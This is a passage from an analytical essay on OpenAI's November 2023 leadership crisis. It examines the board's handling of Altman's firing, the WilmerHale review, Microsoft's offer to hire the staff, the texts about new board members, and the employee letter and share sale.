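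Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. The full text did stay out of the press during the crisis, but a disappearing email was also little use for convincing anyone later. Although lawyers kept copies, the main accusation became widely known only through the lawsuit, two years after the firing.

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. This is consistent with acting by written consent, which needed no meeting. They gave Murati less than a day's notice and seem to have assumed she would defend the decision because she had supplied so much of the evidence for it.

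According to Toner, Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought that legitimizing it was partly Murati's job, and said that "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Each side was waiting for the other to make the case to the staff. The directors could have discovered this by talking with Murati for longer a week earlier, but she might have told Altman. She soon joined the effort to bring him back.

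Microsoft got still less warning, though accounts differ on how much. Axios reported that day that the company learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft heard "just moments before" it happened. According to exhibits that GeekWire reviewed, Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out, which was earlier still than the public announcement. The exhibits are the better guide on timing. The accounts may also differ because word took a while to spread from the two executives to the rest of Microsoft. In every account, Nadella had no time to ask questions or object before the decision took effect.

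The worry about leaks also applied to Microsoft, because Nadella worked closely with Altman. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Nadella complained that nobody would tell him why the board had fired Altman. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, began calling people to find out what Altman had done. "We were looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing," he told The New Yorker. He was looking for a single grave offense, but the directors had never accused Altman of one.

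The directors also did not put their accusations to Altman before they fired him. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read him a short statement. On a later call, the directors pressed him about a pattern of deception. People on that call told Farrow and Marantz that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not remember saying this. An answer like that would have been much more useful to the directors if he had given it before the firing, in response to specific questions they had written down.

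### A short statement and a long silence

In its Friday announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The board was following legal advice in keeping the wording vague, according to The New Yorker. Detailed accusations might have led Altman to sue, and some rested on secondhand reports. The directors probably also found it hard to describe their evidence without exposing Murati, who showed no wish to tell her team about her part in it.

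But the staff read that sentence as a hint at something terrible, and nothing terrible emerged. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that announcing the firing on a Friday afternoon also deprived employees of time to talk it through with their managers, and that "it just looks fishy." Pozner thought the directors might have made the right decision but undermined it by carrying it out badly.

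On Sunday the board issued another statement, saying that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This was closer to the real complaint but still gave no examples, and Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". None of the incidents that McCauley later confirmed reached the staff in a form they could judge. The board could at least have told them about the GPT-4 approvals without mentioning Murati, because Toner had checked those herself.

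The board's silence about its reasons continued after the crisis ended. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in an interview on 7 December that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to try to make her restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023). She did not explain her reasons for firing him in detail until the following May, when he had been back at work for six months.

In his deposition, Sutskever said that "the process was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". This is odd, given that he had thought about firing Altman for a year. Most likely, the four directors concentrated on getting the decision through without Altman noticing and put very little effort into preparing for the days that would follow. A more experienced board might have kept the secret just as closely and still had a second document ready for Friday afternoon, describing three or four incidents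 the directors could prove.

### The WilmerHale investigation

The directors who gave up their seats agreed to leave only if there was an investigation. Altman resisted, according to Farrow and Marantz, and told two people that the mere existence of an inquiry would make him look guilty, which he denies. He eventually accepted a "review" of "recent events". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors, insisted on controlling it.

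On 8 December 2023, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, according to OpenAI's published summary. Sutskever was among the people they questioned.

OpenAI announced the result of the review on 8 March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers had concluded that the old board acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They traced the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. They accepted that the directors had believed they were dealing with a management problem and had not expected to destabilize the company. Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review* quotes them as faulting the board for acting without notice to "key stakeholders", without "a full inquiry" and without giving Altman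 a chance to respond.

"Did not mandate removal" means only that the directors were not obliged to fire Altman, which nobody had argued, though many people took the phrase as an acquittal. A board can have good reasons to replace a chief executive even when it doesn't have to, and the finding about broad discretion leaves room for that. On the same day, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, according to OpenAI (2024).

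The public got a summary of about 800 words. People involved in the investigation told Farrow and Marantz that OpenAI released no report because WilmerHale never wrote one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally, and one person close to the inquiry said the two directors' personal attorneys had advised against putting the findings in writing. Taylor said the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". Private companies sometimes avoid written findings to limit their legal liability, but a charity controlled OpenAI and the case was notorious. When Uber's board commissioned an outside investigation in 2017, the investigating firm released a 13-page summary.

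Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. One employee who was interviewed said the lawyers wanted to hear about the days of the crisis and "not the history of his integrity", which was what the old board had acted on. Others held back because they did not trust the lawyers to keep them anonymous. Some of the lawyers defended the work as independent and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough. Zilis testified that she was concerned "more than anything else" that the firm had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he had been too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

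Most of these critics are anonymous, and Zilis has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI. Their complaint is still hard to dismiss, because without a written report no outsider can compare the lawyers' conclusions with their evidence. Even directors who joined later may have been unable to do so. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Farrow and Marantz that this was "an absolute, outright lie", and some board members said the doubts might require another investigation.

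## What did Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff change?

When the board fired Altman on Friday, employees who wanted to follow him had no company to join. Altman could start one, but it would have lacked GPT-4, a supercomputer and ready money to compensate recruits for the OpenAI profit participation units they left behind. Microsoft could provide all three, and its offer to do so made leaving OpenAI much less of a sacrifice. The directors also had to consider that the same people might go on building the same technology at a company whose board was not bound to OpenAI's mission.

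### What Microsoft already had

The fullest public description of the contracts comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened an inquiry in December 2023 into whether the crisis had given Microsoft control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes an agreement of January 2023, running to 2030, that gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept identical rights, so the licence in effect excluded only third companies. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft could also place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI.

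Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, to which OpenAI kept the sole rights. According to GeekWire, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described the 2023 agreement as already including AGI. The CMA is the better authority because it examined the contracts, and Piedmont Exedra's trial report also dates the inclusion of AGI to 2025.

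For the time being, Microsoft could use the models that OpenAI was selling. Its license excluded AGI, so the directors could in theory have retaliated by declaring GPT-4 to be AGI. But they had not made that declaration before, and making it during the fight over Altman would have looked like a pretext.

In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, industry analysts at SemiAnalysis tried to estimate how much those rights would help a new team. Microsoft had access to GPT-4's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that in effect make up the model. The analysts did not know whether Altman's team could also use the data and code used to train it. If the team could, it would start almost where it had left off. If not, they guessed it would be delayed by four to six months, compared with more than a year for a start-up.

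Computing power was the second source of leverage. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft was building a series of supercomputers that OpenAI had to buy. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use this control to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. SemiAnalysis believed that Microsoft had been planning to deliver more computing than its contracts required. If so, it could have redirected the surplus to Altman without breaking those contracts. Neither GeekWire nor the CMA describes Microsoft threatening to do so that week.

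Microsoft had also invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and at one point had supplied 98% of the capital in its for-profit business, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. SemiAnalysis thought most of the investment took the form of computing credits. If OpenAI had fallen out with Microsoft, it would have needed a new source of both cash and computers while its researchers were threatening to leave.

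Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 contracts with OpenAI allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It never did, and the 2023 contracts dropped the right. When the board fired Altman ten months later, Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, though it had enormous leverage over the company.

Satya Nadella told the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) on Monday 20 November that Microsoft's customers would have nothing to worry about if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, Musk's lawyers presented that line as a boast about control. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

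He was probably overstating Microsoft's independence to calm its customers. He testified that Microsoft had handed much of its central AI development to OpenAI and had taken on "a massive dependency" by doing so, GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had gone without one. It also had a lot to lose. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on the investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

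The licence gave Microsoft the existing models but not the people who could make the next one. Nadella partly conceded this to Swisher when he said that, in the end, "it's about the human capital of any organization". Hiring Altman and his staff would give Microsoft the people it lacked.

### From "one idea" to a public offer

On Saturday evening, less than 13 hours after texting Altman about his "one idea", Nadella forwarded him Brad Smith's message about Microsoft RAI Inc., and Altman replied "kk." Once Microsoft had filed the papers, it would fund the subsidiary, whose initials stood for "responsible artificial intelligence", and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

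Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by Saturday morning, but Smith's message shows that the papers for it were still unfiled that night. Even so, Altman went into Sunday's negotiations at OpenAI's offices knowing he had somewhere else to take his team.

Those negotiations failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear. At 11:53 p.m. on Sunday, Nadella posted that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). In the same post, he said he looked forward to working with Shear and that Microsoft was still committed to OpenAI. He promised Altman the title of chief executive of the new group, and cited GitHub, LinkedIn and Mojang, the maker of *Minecraft*, as companies that had kept their own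 identities after Microsoft bought them.

It is unclear whether Altman ever became a Microsoft employee. The CMA refers to Microsoft "temporarily hiring him", while GeekWire says only that Microsoft was prepared to hire him. Altman wrote on Tuesday that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening", when that seemed the best path for him and the team.

On Sunday night Microsoft had named only two people, but by Monday its offer extended to everyone at OpenAI. When Swisher asked whether OpenAI's employees had been promised jobs, Nadella confirmed it and said that "anyone who wants to join us" could. Kevin Scott repeated this publicly at 6:31 on Tuesday morning, after most of the staff had signed the employee letter. Windows Central mentioned a rumor that the newcomers would work from LinkedIn's offices in San Francisco, which would have spared them a move to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle.

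### What the $25 billion was for

Microsoft calculated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. According to GeekWire, the money would have matched employees' compensation and their unvested equity, the stakes they had not yet earned. The American Bazaar describes the estimate similarly. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from Nadella's testimony, "up to $29 billion". Perhaps the first number was an estimate and the second a ceiling.

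Divided among some 770 employees, $25 billion comes to an average of roughly $32 million each, and $29 billion to almost $38 million. The real amounts would have varied enormously between an early researcher and someone who had joined that summer. SemiAnalysis guessed that people who had been at OpenAI for several years would get packages of more than $10 million in Microsoft stock, which they would earn over time.

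Very little of the $25 billion can have been for salaries, since paying 770 people a million dollars each would cost $0.77 billion a year. The rest must have been meant mostly to replace the employees' claims on OpenAI's future profits. The $25 billion was about 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation in the pending tender offer. So Microsoft was preparing to pay roughly the price of a large stake in OpenAI, and would have received the workforce instead.

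The $25 billion was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Swisher suggested to Nadella that he might have "got this company for free", and investors seem to have taken a similar view. New York magazine's introduction to the interview credited the news of Altman's hiring with adding $56 billion to Microsoft's market value. Those investors did not know about the $25 billion. When Swisher asked what funding the new team would get, Nadella said the beauty of doing things inside Microsoft was that "I don't have to talk to you about it".

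### How the alternatives changed

Before the offer, Altman's fallback was a start-up. According to SemiAnalysis, he and Brockman had considered one but would have struggled to get enough computing power to build a successor to GPT-4 before Anthropic or Google did. Microsoft's offer removed that problem and meant Altman could turn down a poor settlement with the board and still lead most of his old team.

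The main change for the staff was that they could leave together. Good AI researchers could already find work elsewhere, and Swisher mentioned that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was trying to recruit some of them. But a researcher who took a job at another company would lose colleagues, access to OpenAI's models and probably any units not yet earned. Few people also want to be the only one to resign. Because Microsoft had room for everyone, its offer made it much safer to threaten to leave.

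Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, Luciano-Adams reported. She said that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave, and that Altman gained leverage to demand his job back. Toner had a reason to stress outside pressure, since it makes the board's retreat look less like a failure of nerve. But her account fits the timing and follows from the licence.

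Microsoft's offer meant that the staff could leave OpenAI together and keep doing similar work, so their departure would do little to slow the AI race that worried the directors. Had the staff scattered instead, the directors could have told themselves that weakening OpenAI would at least slow that race. At Microsoft, the researchers would work for a company whose chief executive testified that its responsibility was to its shareholders. The AGI exclusion probably would not have helped, because it applied to OpenAI's technology and not to what the same people later invented at Microsoft. The nonprofit would have kept full formal authority over OpenAI, but most of the work it existed to oversee would have moved outside its control.

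Microsoft needed no new legal right for any of this, because it had held the licence and the computers since before the firing. Nadella told Swisher that "on Friday I could have done exactly what I'm going to do today". The directors could have foreseen the danger by reading the contracts, though they had no way to be sure that Microsoft would spend $25 billion on the plan or have the paperwork ready by the following evening.

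The offer also meant that Microsoft would keep its access to the team whether or not Altman went back to OpenAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the court. He said he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or going to Google or to Musk's company, xAI.

### Would the staff have gone, and would Microsoft have paid?

Some people doubted at the time that employees who had chosen a start-up, and hoped to get rich from it, would want to work for one of the largest corporations in the world. SemiAnalysis dismissed these doubts, arguing that Microsoft could match the money and might even let the subsidiary issue its own equity. SemiAnalysis's confidence deserves some skepticism, because it described a "mass exodus" to Microsoft as already happening when only a handful of people had resigned.

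The reluctance was plausible, and some who signed the employee letter may well have hoped they would never have to act on it. But the offer could work as long as employees preferred Microsoft to an OpenAI without Altman, which might soon have no money and few of their colleagues, even if they would rather have stayed at OpenAI under him. Not all 770 had to go, because losing the few dozen people who knew how to train the largest models would have done most of the damage. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, had already quit.

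Nadella was not keen on the plan either. He said in his deposition that it was "definitely not my preferred thing", though he was choosing "in a world of bad choices". He thought the worst outcome would be the staff leaving for Microsoft's competitors. He was a defendant when he said this, but his account is believable because he had said much the same in public in 2023. He told Swisher then that he had told OpenAI over the weekend that Microsoft "would be happy for Sam to come back".

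Nadella would rather have seen Altman reinstated than hire OpenAI's staff. Such reluctance usually weakens a threat, but it made little difference here because only the directors could reinstate Altman. If they refused and the staff began to leave, Microsoft would have to either pay for the team or watch rivals hire it. With a $92 billion return at stake, paying was the obvious decision. For the threat to work, the directors only had to believe that Nadella would hire the staff rather than lose them to Google.

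In court, Nadella gave another reason for the offer, saying he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", who he feared would leave en masse. It is hard to see how the offer could have done this, since it made the employees less dependent on the board and could have calmed them only by helping to bring Altman back.

Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, Atkins reported, and nothing in the published texts contradicts him. But he did demand changes to OpenAI's governance, telling Swisher that Microsoft was "never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised like this" and would make sure that "the governance gets fixed". He said this on the day nearly all the company's staff threatened to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so the board had enough reason to reinstate Altman without a separate demand.

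The CMA was more cautious after reading internal documents from both companies. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the week's events. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other executives. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that OpenAI's staff and executives also played important parts. It was deciding a question of competition law, whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it. Its finding that Microsoft did not have control does not rule out that Microsoft had a great deal of leverage.

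### The texts about the new board

By Tuesday 21 November the directors were discussing terms with Shear, and Altman wanted to know which new directors Microsoft could accept. That morning he texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". When he asked about one candidate, Nadella answered "No". In January 2026 the court released the exchange with the names blacked out. A fuller version came out during Nadella's testimony in May, and GeekWire published the names.

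Scott's "Strong strong no" was about Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out his links to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors.

Other candidates were better received. Scott called Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb, "great". Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive ("solid, thoughtful, calm"), and Leslie Kilgore, former head of marketing at Netflix. Scott's longer list included Jeff Weiner, former chief executive of LinkedIn; Julia Hartz, a co-founder of Eventbrite; Emilie Choi, president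 of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; and Amy Rao, a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. Scott also offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he said he was not really serious, and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.

Altman then proposed the arrangement he thought he could get: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo as directors, with himself as chief executive but off the board. Smith disliked it and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry", whom he called smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. Altman said he would accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. When it seemed settled, Altman thanked the three Microsoft executives and said he looked forward to "a long-term configuration you can really depend on".

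Musk's lawyers treated the thread as proof that Microsoft had picked the charity's new board. Outside court, Marc Toberoff pointed out that Nadella had a duty to maximize Microsoft's profits and said that "a fully for-profit, giant corporation" was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored anything he suggested. Taylor, who now chairs the board, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones.

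The outcome supports Nadella's account more than Toberoff's. None of the people Microsoft suggested joined the board that week, but Summers did, despite Smith's objection. Desmond-Hellmann became a director the following March. The CMA also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was "not decisive", though it blacked out part of its reasoning.

But the texts still describe something the nonprofit's structure was supposed to prevent. Altman was negotiating over who would supervise him and investigate his dismissal, and he checked the names with an investor that had no right to choose directors. His asking whether Microsoft could "live with it" suggests he thought its answer mattered. Microsoft's objection to Greene and Gordon was also purely commercial. Ties to Google or Amazon were a problem for Microsoft, but they did not obviously disqualify someone from overseeing a charity whose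 duty was to humanity.

Nadella told the jury that the outgoing board's handling of the firing was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". He wondered whether jealousy or poor communication lay behind the dismissal. The directors were partly to blame for his low opinion of them, because they had left him to guess at their reasons.

Before it split, the old board had considered several AI safety researchers for its empty seats. A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of his suggestions for the new board had a background in safety. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He said OpenAI needed a board mature enough to make sure the company "doesn't blow up". In November 2023, a day before the texts about the new board, he had told Swisher that AI development needed "oversight and safety boards and with real teeth".

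## Why did nearly all employees threaten to leave, and how much did the share sale matter?

At 11:53 p.m. on Sunday 19 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. At 6:49 the next morning, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Their letter mentions a "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, so the final version must date from after Nadella's post. Around 500 people signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Roughly two-thirds of the company therefore seems to have signed overnight, within about seven hours.

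### The employee letter

The employees demanded that all the directors resign, as Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported. They also wanted the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor joined the board, but Hurd, the former director whom Altman had expected to return, did not.

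Signing the employees' letter was not a resignation and did not oblige anyone to resign, so the threat was less firm than the headlines suggested. The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, but they did not mention pay.

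Most of the letter was about the board's competence. In a passage printed in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the employees complained that the directors had rejected the leadership team's advice to resign, which the letter called "the most stabilizing path forward", and had then replaced Murati as interim chief executive after two days. The letter also quoted the board as saying that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", a remark Sutskever attributed to Toner in his deposition. An employee who knew nothing of the case against Altman could easily have taken the remark to mean that the board did not care whether the company survived.

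The number of signatures rose all day. Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, posted that about 650 of 770 people had signed, and The Decoder (2023) later updated the figure to 730. The published letter lagged behind, with 599 names in the version Silicon Republic described. By the end of Monday the total was 747, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though most accounts use 745. Either way, all but about 25 employees had signed, or about 97% of the staff.

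The letter circulated as a shared online document. Brockman later said that the rush to support him and Altman temporarily crashed Google Docs, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. He also described employees canceling their Thanksgiving plans and crowding into backyards around the Bay Area to make speeches about what to do next, which means many of them had already discussed the firing in person.

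The employees may have had outside help with their letter. Fortune's editor-in-chief wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it, but she did not name the firm or her source. If she was right, investors with no vote at OpenAI pressed their case through employees the board needed to keep. Help with drafting would still not explain why 745 employees signed.

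### Why it is hard to quit together

Most of the staff seem to have sided with Altman well before Monday. On Saturday night, so many posted their support that SemiAnalysis called it "the night of a hundred hearts". But only a handful had resigned by then.

Whether resigning made sense for an employee depended on what the others did. If nearly everybody stayed, someone who quit would lose their colleagues and their unearned units, and OpenAI would carry on without them. If nearly everybody left, someone who stayed would be working for a company with almost no staff. So whether everyone was staying or everyone was leaving, no employee would gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a *coordination problem*. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do.

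A public count can help a walkout grow. Suppose each employee will join only after a certain share of colleagues has committed. A few will go first, many want to see half the company commit, and the most cautious want to see nine-tenths. If nobody can see how many others are willing, all but the boldest wait, and the company can look calm even though almost everyone would leave if the rest did. Once the count is visible, 500 signatures out of 770 employees (65%) are enough for everyone who was waiting for a majority. Their signatures might raise the total to 650 (84%), which is enough for those who wanted four-fifths, and more cautious employees can join as the total rises. The thresholds are invented, but the totals are those reported on Monday.

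The threat was also easier to sign because it was conditional. Nobody would have to leave if the board gave in, so an employee could sign without wanting to work for Microsoft.

Employees could see from the count how many others might leave, and Microsoft's offer gave them a place to go together. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Salesforce was offering to match OpenAI researchers' pay that day, but few colleagues were likely to follow anyone who accepted.

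Microsoft's promise on pay became public only after most of the signatures were in. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) described Kevin Scott's Tuesday morning post announcing that Microsoft would match OpenAI employees' current compensation. Employees may have heard this privately on Monday or assumed it, but their letter cited a promise of jobs.

### A share sale with two weeks to go

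When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were deciding whether to sell some of their profit participation units. Shontell reported that Thrive Capital's tender offer was due to end in early December and that the money had not yet been wired.

The price was roughly three times the price in the previous sale that spring, which valued OpenAI at $27 billion according to The Information, or about $29 billion according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2024).

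Opportunities to sell were also rare. OpenAI had held only two earlier tender offers, one in mid-2021 and one between April and June 2023, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. With no stock market listing in prospect, someone who missed this sale might have to wait a year or two for the next one, at an unknown price.

The Information reported that Thrive and its partners planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more, from employees and other investors. One of the partners, Ashton Kutcher's firm Sound Ventures, had committed about $100 million before the firing. An equal split of $1 billion among 770 employees would give each about $1.3 million, but nobody expected equal shares. In at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, a current employee could sell up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2024). If that limit applied in November 2023, a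 hundred people selling the maximum would have used up the $1 billion.

Some employees may not have been able to sell any shares. In its October 2025 sale, OpenAI required employees to have held their shares for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. A similar rule in 2023 would have excluded everyone who had joined since late 2021, including everyone hired after ChatGPT launched, but it is not clear whether OpenAI had such a rule then.

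The terms were worse for people who had left. Former employees could sell only $2 million in tender offers where current employees could sell $10 million, and they usually had to wait several months longer. OpenAI excluded those who had joined competitors, a policy it dropped in 2024 after criticism, according to Newsio and Fortune (2024). An employee who resigned in protest on the Friday would therefore have risked missing the sale even if it went ahead. This is another reason why so few people quit on their own, and why threatening to leave together later was more attractive.

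By Saturday the sale was in doubt. The Information's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that three former employees who had planned to take part expected the buyers to either drop the deal or insist on a lower price. That night the site added an update saying the tender offer "appeared safe" because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, after the board had appointed Shear instead, Shontell wrote that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Anyone following the news could see that the sale depended on who ran the company.

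Investors had a similar interest. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, they were expecting a second tender offer in early 2024 that would let early backers sell, and that was now in doubt too. Some investors were considering writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero. The article presents this as a way to pressure the board, because a write-down would make it harder to raise more money.

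The sale recovered almost at once after Altman's return, and The Information reported that it was back on track, still at $86 billion. On 1 December OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide, until 5 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). It had completed the sale by mid-February, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported the same valuation. Five days of chaos and the loss of most of the board had apparently not lowered the price. The buyers seem to have cared much more about whether Altman was in charge than about who supervised him.

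### What one employee stood to gain or lose

Suppose an engineer holds units worth $4 million at the $86 billion valuation. She has earned $3 million of them through length of service, but not yet the other $1 million. The tender offer would let her sell $1 million worth. These figures are illustrative and assume that the unit price moves in line with the company's value.

| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Value of everything else | Total |
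|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | $1 million | $3 million in units | $4 million |
| The board holds and most staff stay | None | About $1.35 million in units, if the valuation falls back to $29 billion | About $1.35 million |
| The board holds, most staff leave and she stays | None | Close to nothing | Close to nothing |
| She moves to Microsoft with matched pay | None | $1 million to $4 million in Microsoft stock, which she earns over several years | $1 million to $4 million |

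The range for Microsoft is wide because "matched" could mean different things. If Microsoft replaced only the units she had not yet earned, she would get $1 million. If it also compensated her for the units that had lost their value, she would get $4 million. The $25 billion that Microsoft expected to spend suggests it meant to be generous, but employees had no public figure to rely on.

Altman's return is the best outcome for her in every version, since even a full match from Microsoft would give her no cash that winter. She would be worst off if she stayed behind while the others left. How she ranks the other two outcomes depends on how generous she expects Microsoft to be. A cautious employee might prefer to stay under the board if she could be sure most of her colleagues would too, but she could not be sure after 500 people had signed.

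Money gave her less reason to sign than to want Altman back. His return would leave her about $2.65 million better off than if the board held on and most of the staff stayed. If her signature raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth about $2,650 to her, and even that is probably too high once hundreds of people have signed. She would get nearly all of the benefit even if she left the signing to others. The sale gave the staff as a group a very strong reason to want Altman back, but something else must also have mattered to the 600th or 700th person to sign, even if it was only that signing was easy.

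### Loyalty, fear and anger

Some employees liked working for Altman. Chelsea Voss, posting as chelseavoss (2023) the day after the letter, wrote that she felt safe expressing herself to leadership and chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders". She asked the board to consider the "real and tangible value for humanity" that OpenAI had created. One reply said that of course the value of her units mattered too. Its writer couldn't have known her motives. Loyalty to Altman and an interest in the sale would both have led to the same action, so we can't tell from her post how much each mattered.

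Employees also posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which was as much about one another as about Altman. They had good reason to fear that the company would collapse. Senior researchers had already resigned, the executives were predicting the end of the company, and the third chief executive in three days had just arrived. An employee could want to prevent a collapse to protect their units, their job, their friends' jobs or the research itself.

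That fear could move someone who cared only about the mission. Fortune (2023) wrote a few days later that each employee would now have to ask whether they supported "a lot of people getting rich", a phrase of Altman's, or OpenAI's original purpose. The choice was less clear on the Monday. If the staff were going to Microsoft anyway, a safety researcher might do more good there than at an OpenAI that had lost its staff, and might do the most good if Altman came back and everyone stayed. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. Someone who agreed with him could sign the employees' letter in good conscience.

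Sutskever said he was "not concerned" about losing his equity, but he was a co-founder whom almost any AI company would have hired. His answer is weak evidence of how other employees felt, especially an engineer whose units were most of her savings.

Because the board did not explain why it had removed Altman, employees could be angry at the directors whether or not they admired him. The board had also given them no case to weigh against their other reasons for signing, such as the prospect of $1 million in cash from the share sale.

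### Pressure to sign

The visible count of signatures helped employees act together, but it also put pressure on them to sign. Employees who had not signed were still in the majority when the count stood at 100 out of 770. Once it reached 745, only 25 were left, and anyone in the company could work out their names. If Altman returned, as the letter demanded, they would be working for him.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had some basis for this, since she had heard complaints about him from senior staff before the firing. The claim also suited her, because it made the near-unanimity look less like a rejection of her decision. Voss's statement that she felt safe with the leadership is evidence against the claim, though people who feel unsafe are unlikely to post about it under their own names.

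Employees could have felt pressure to sign without anyone threatening them. At three in the morning, with colleagues messaging one another and hundreds of names already on the list, some may have signed simply because everyone else was signing. This very likely had some effect on the last hundred or two. It is a weaker explanation for the first few hundred, who signed before there was a large majority to join, and for Saturday night, when employees posted their support without a list.

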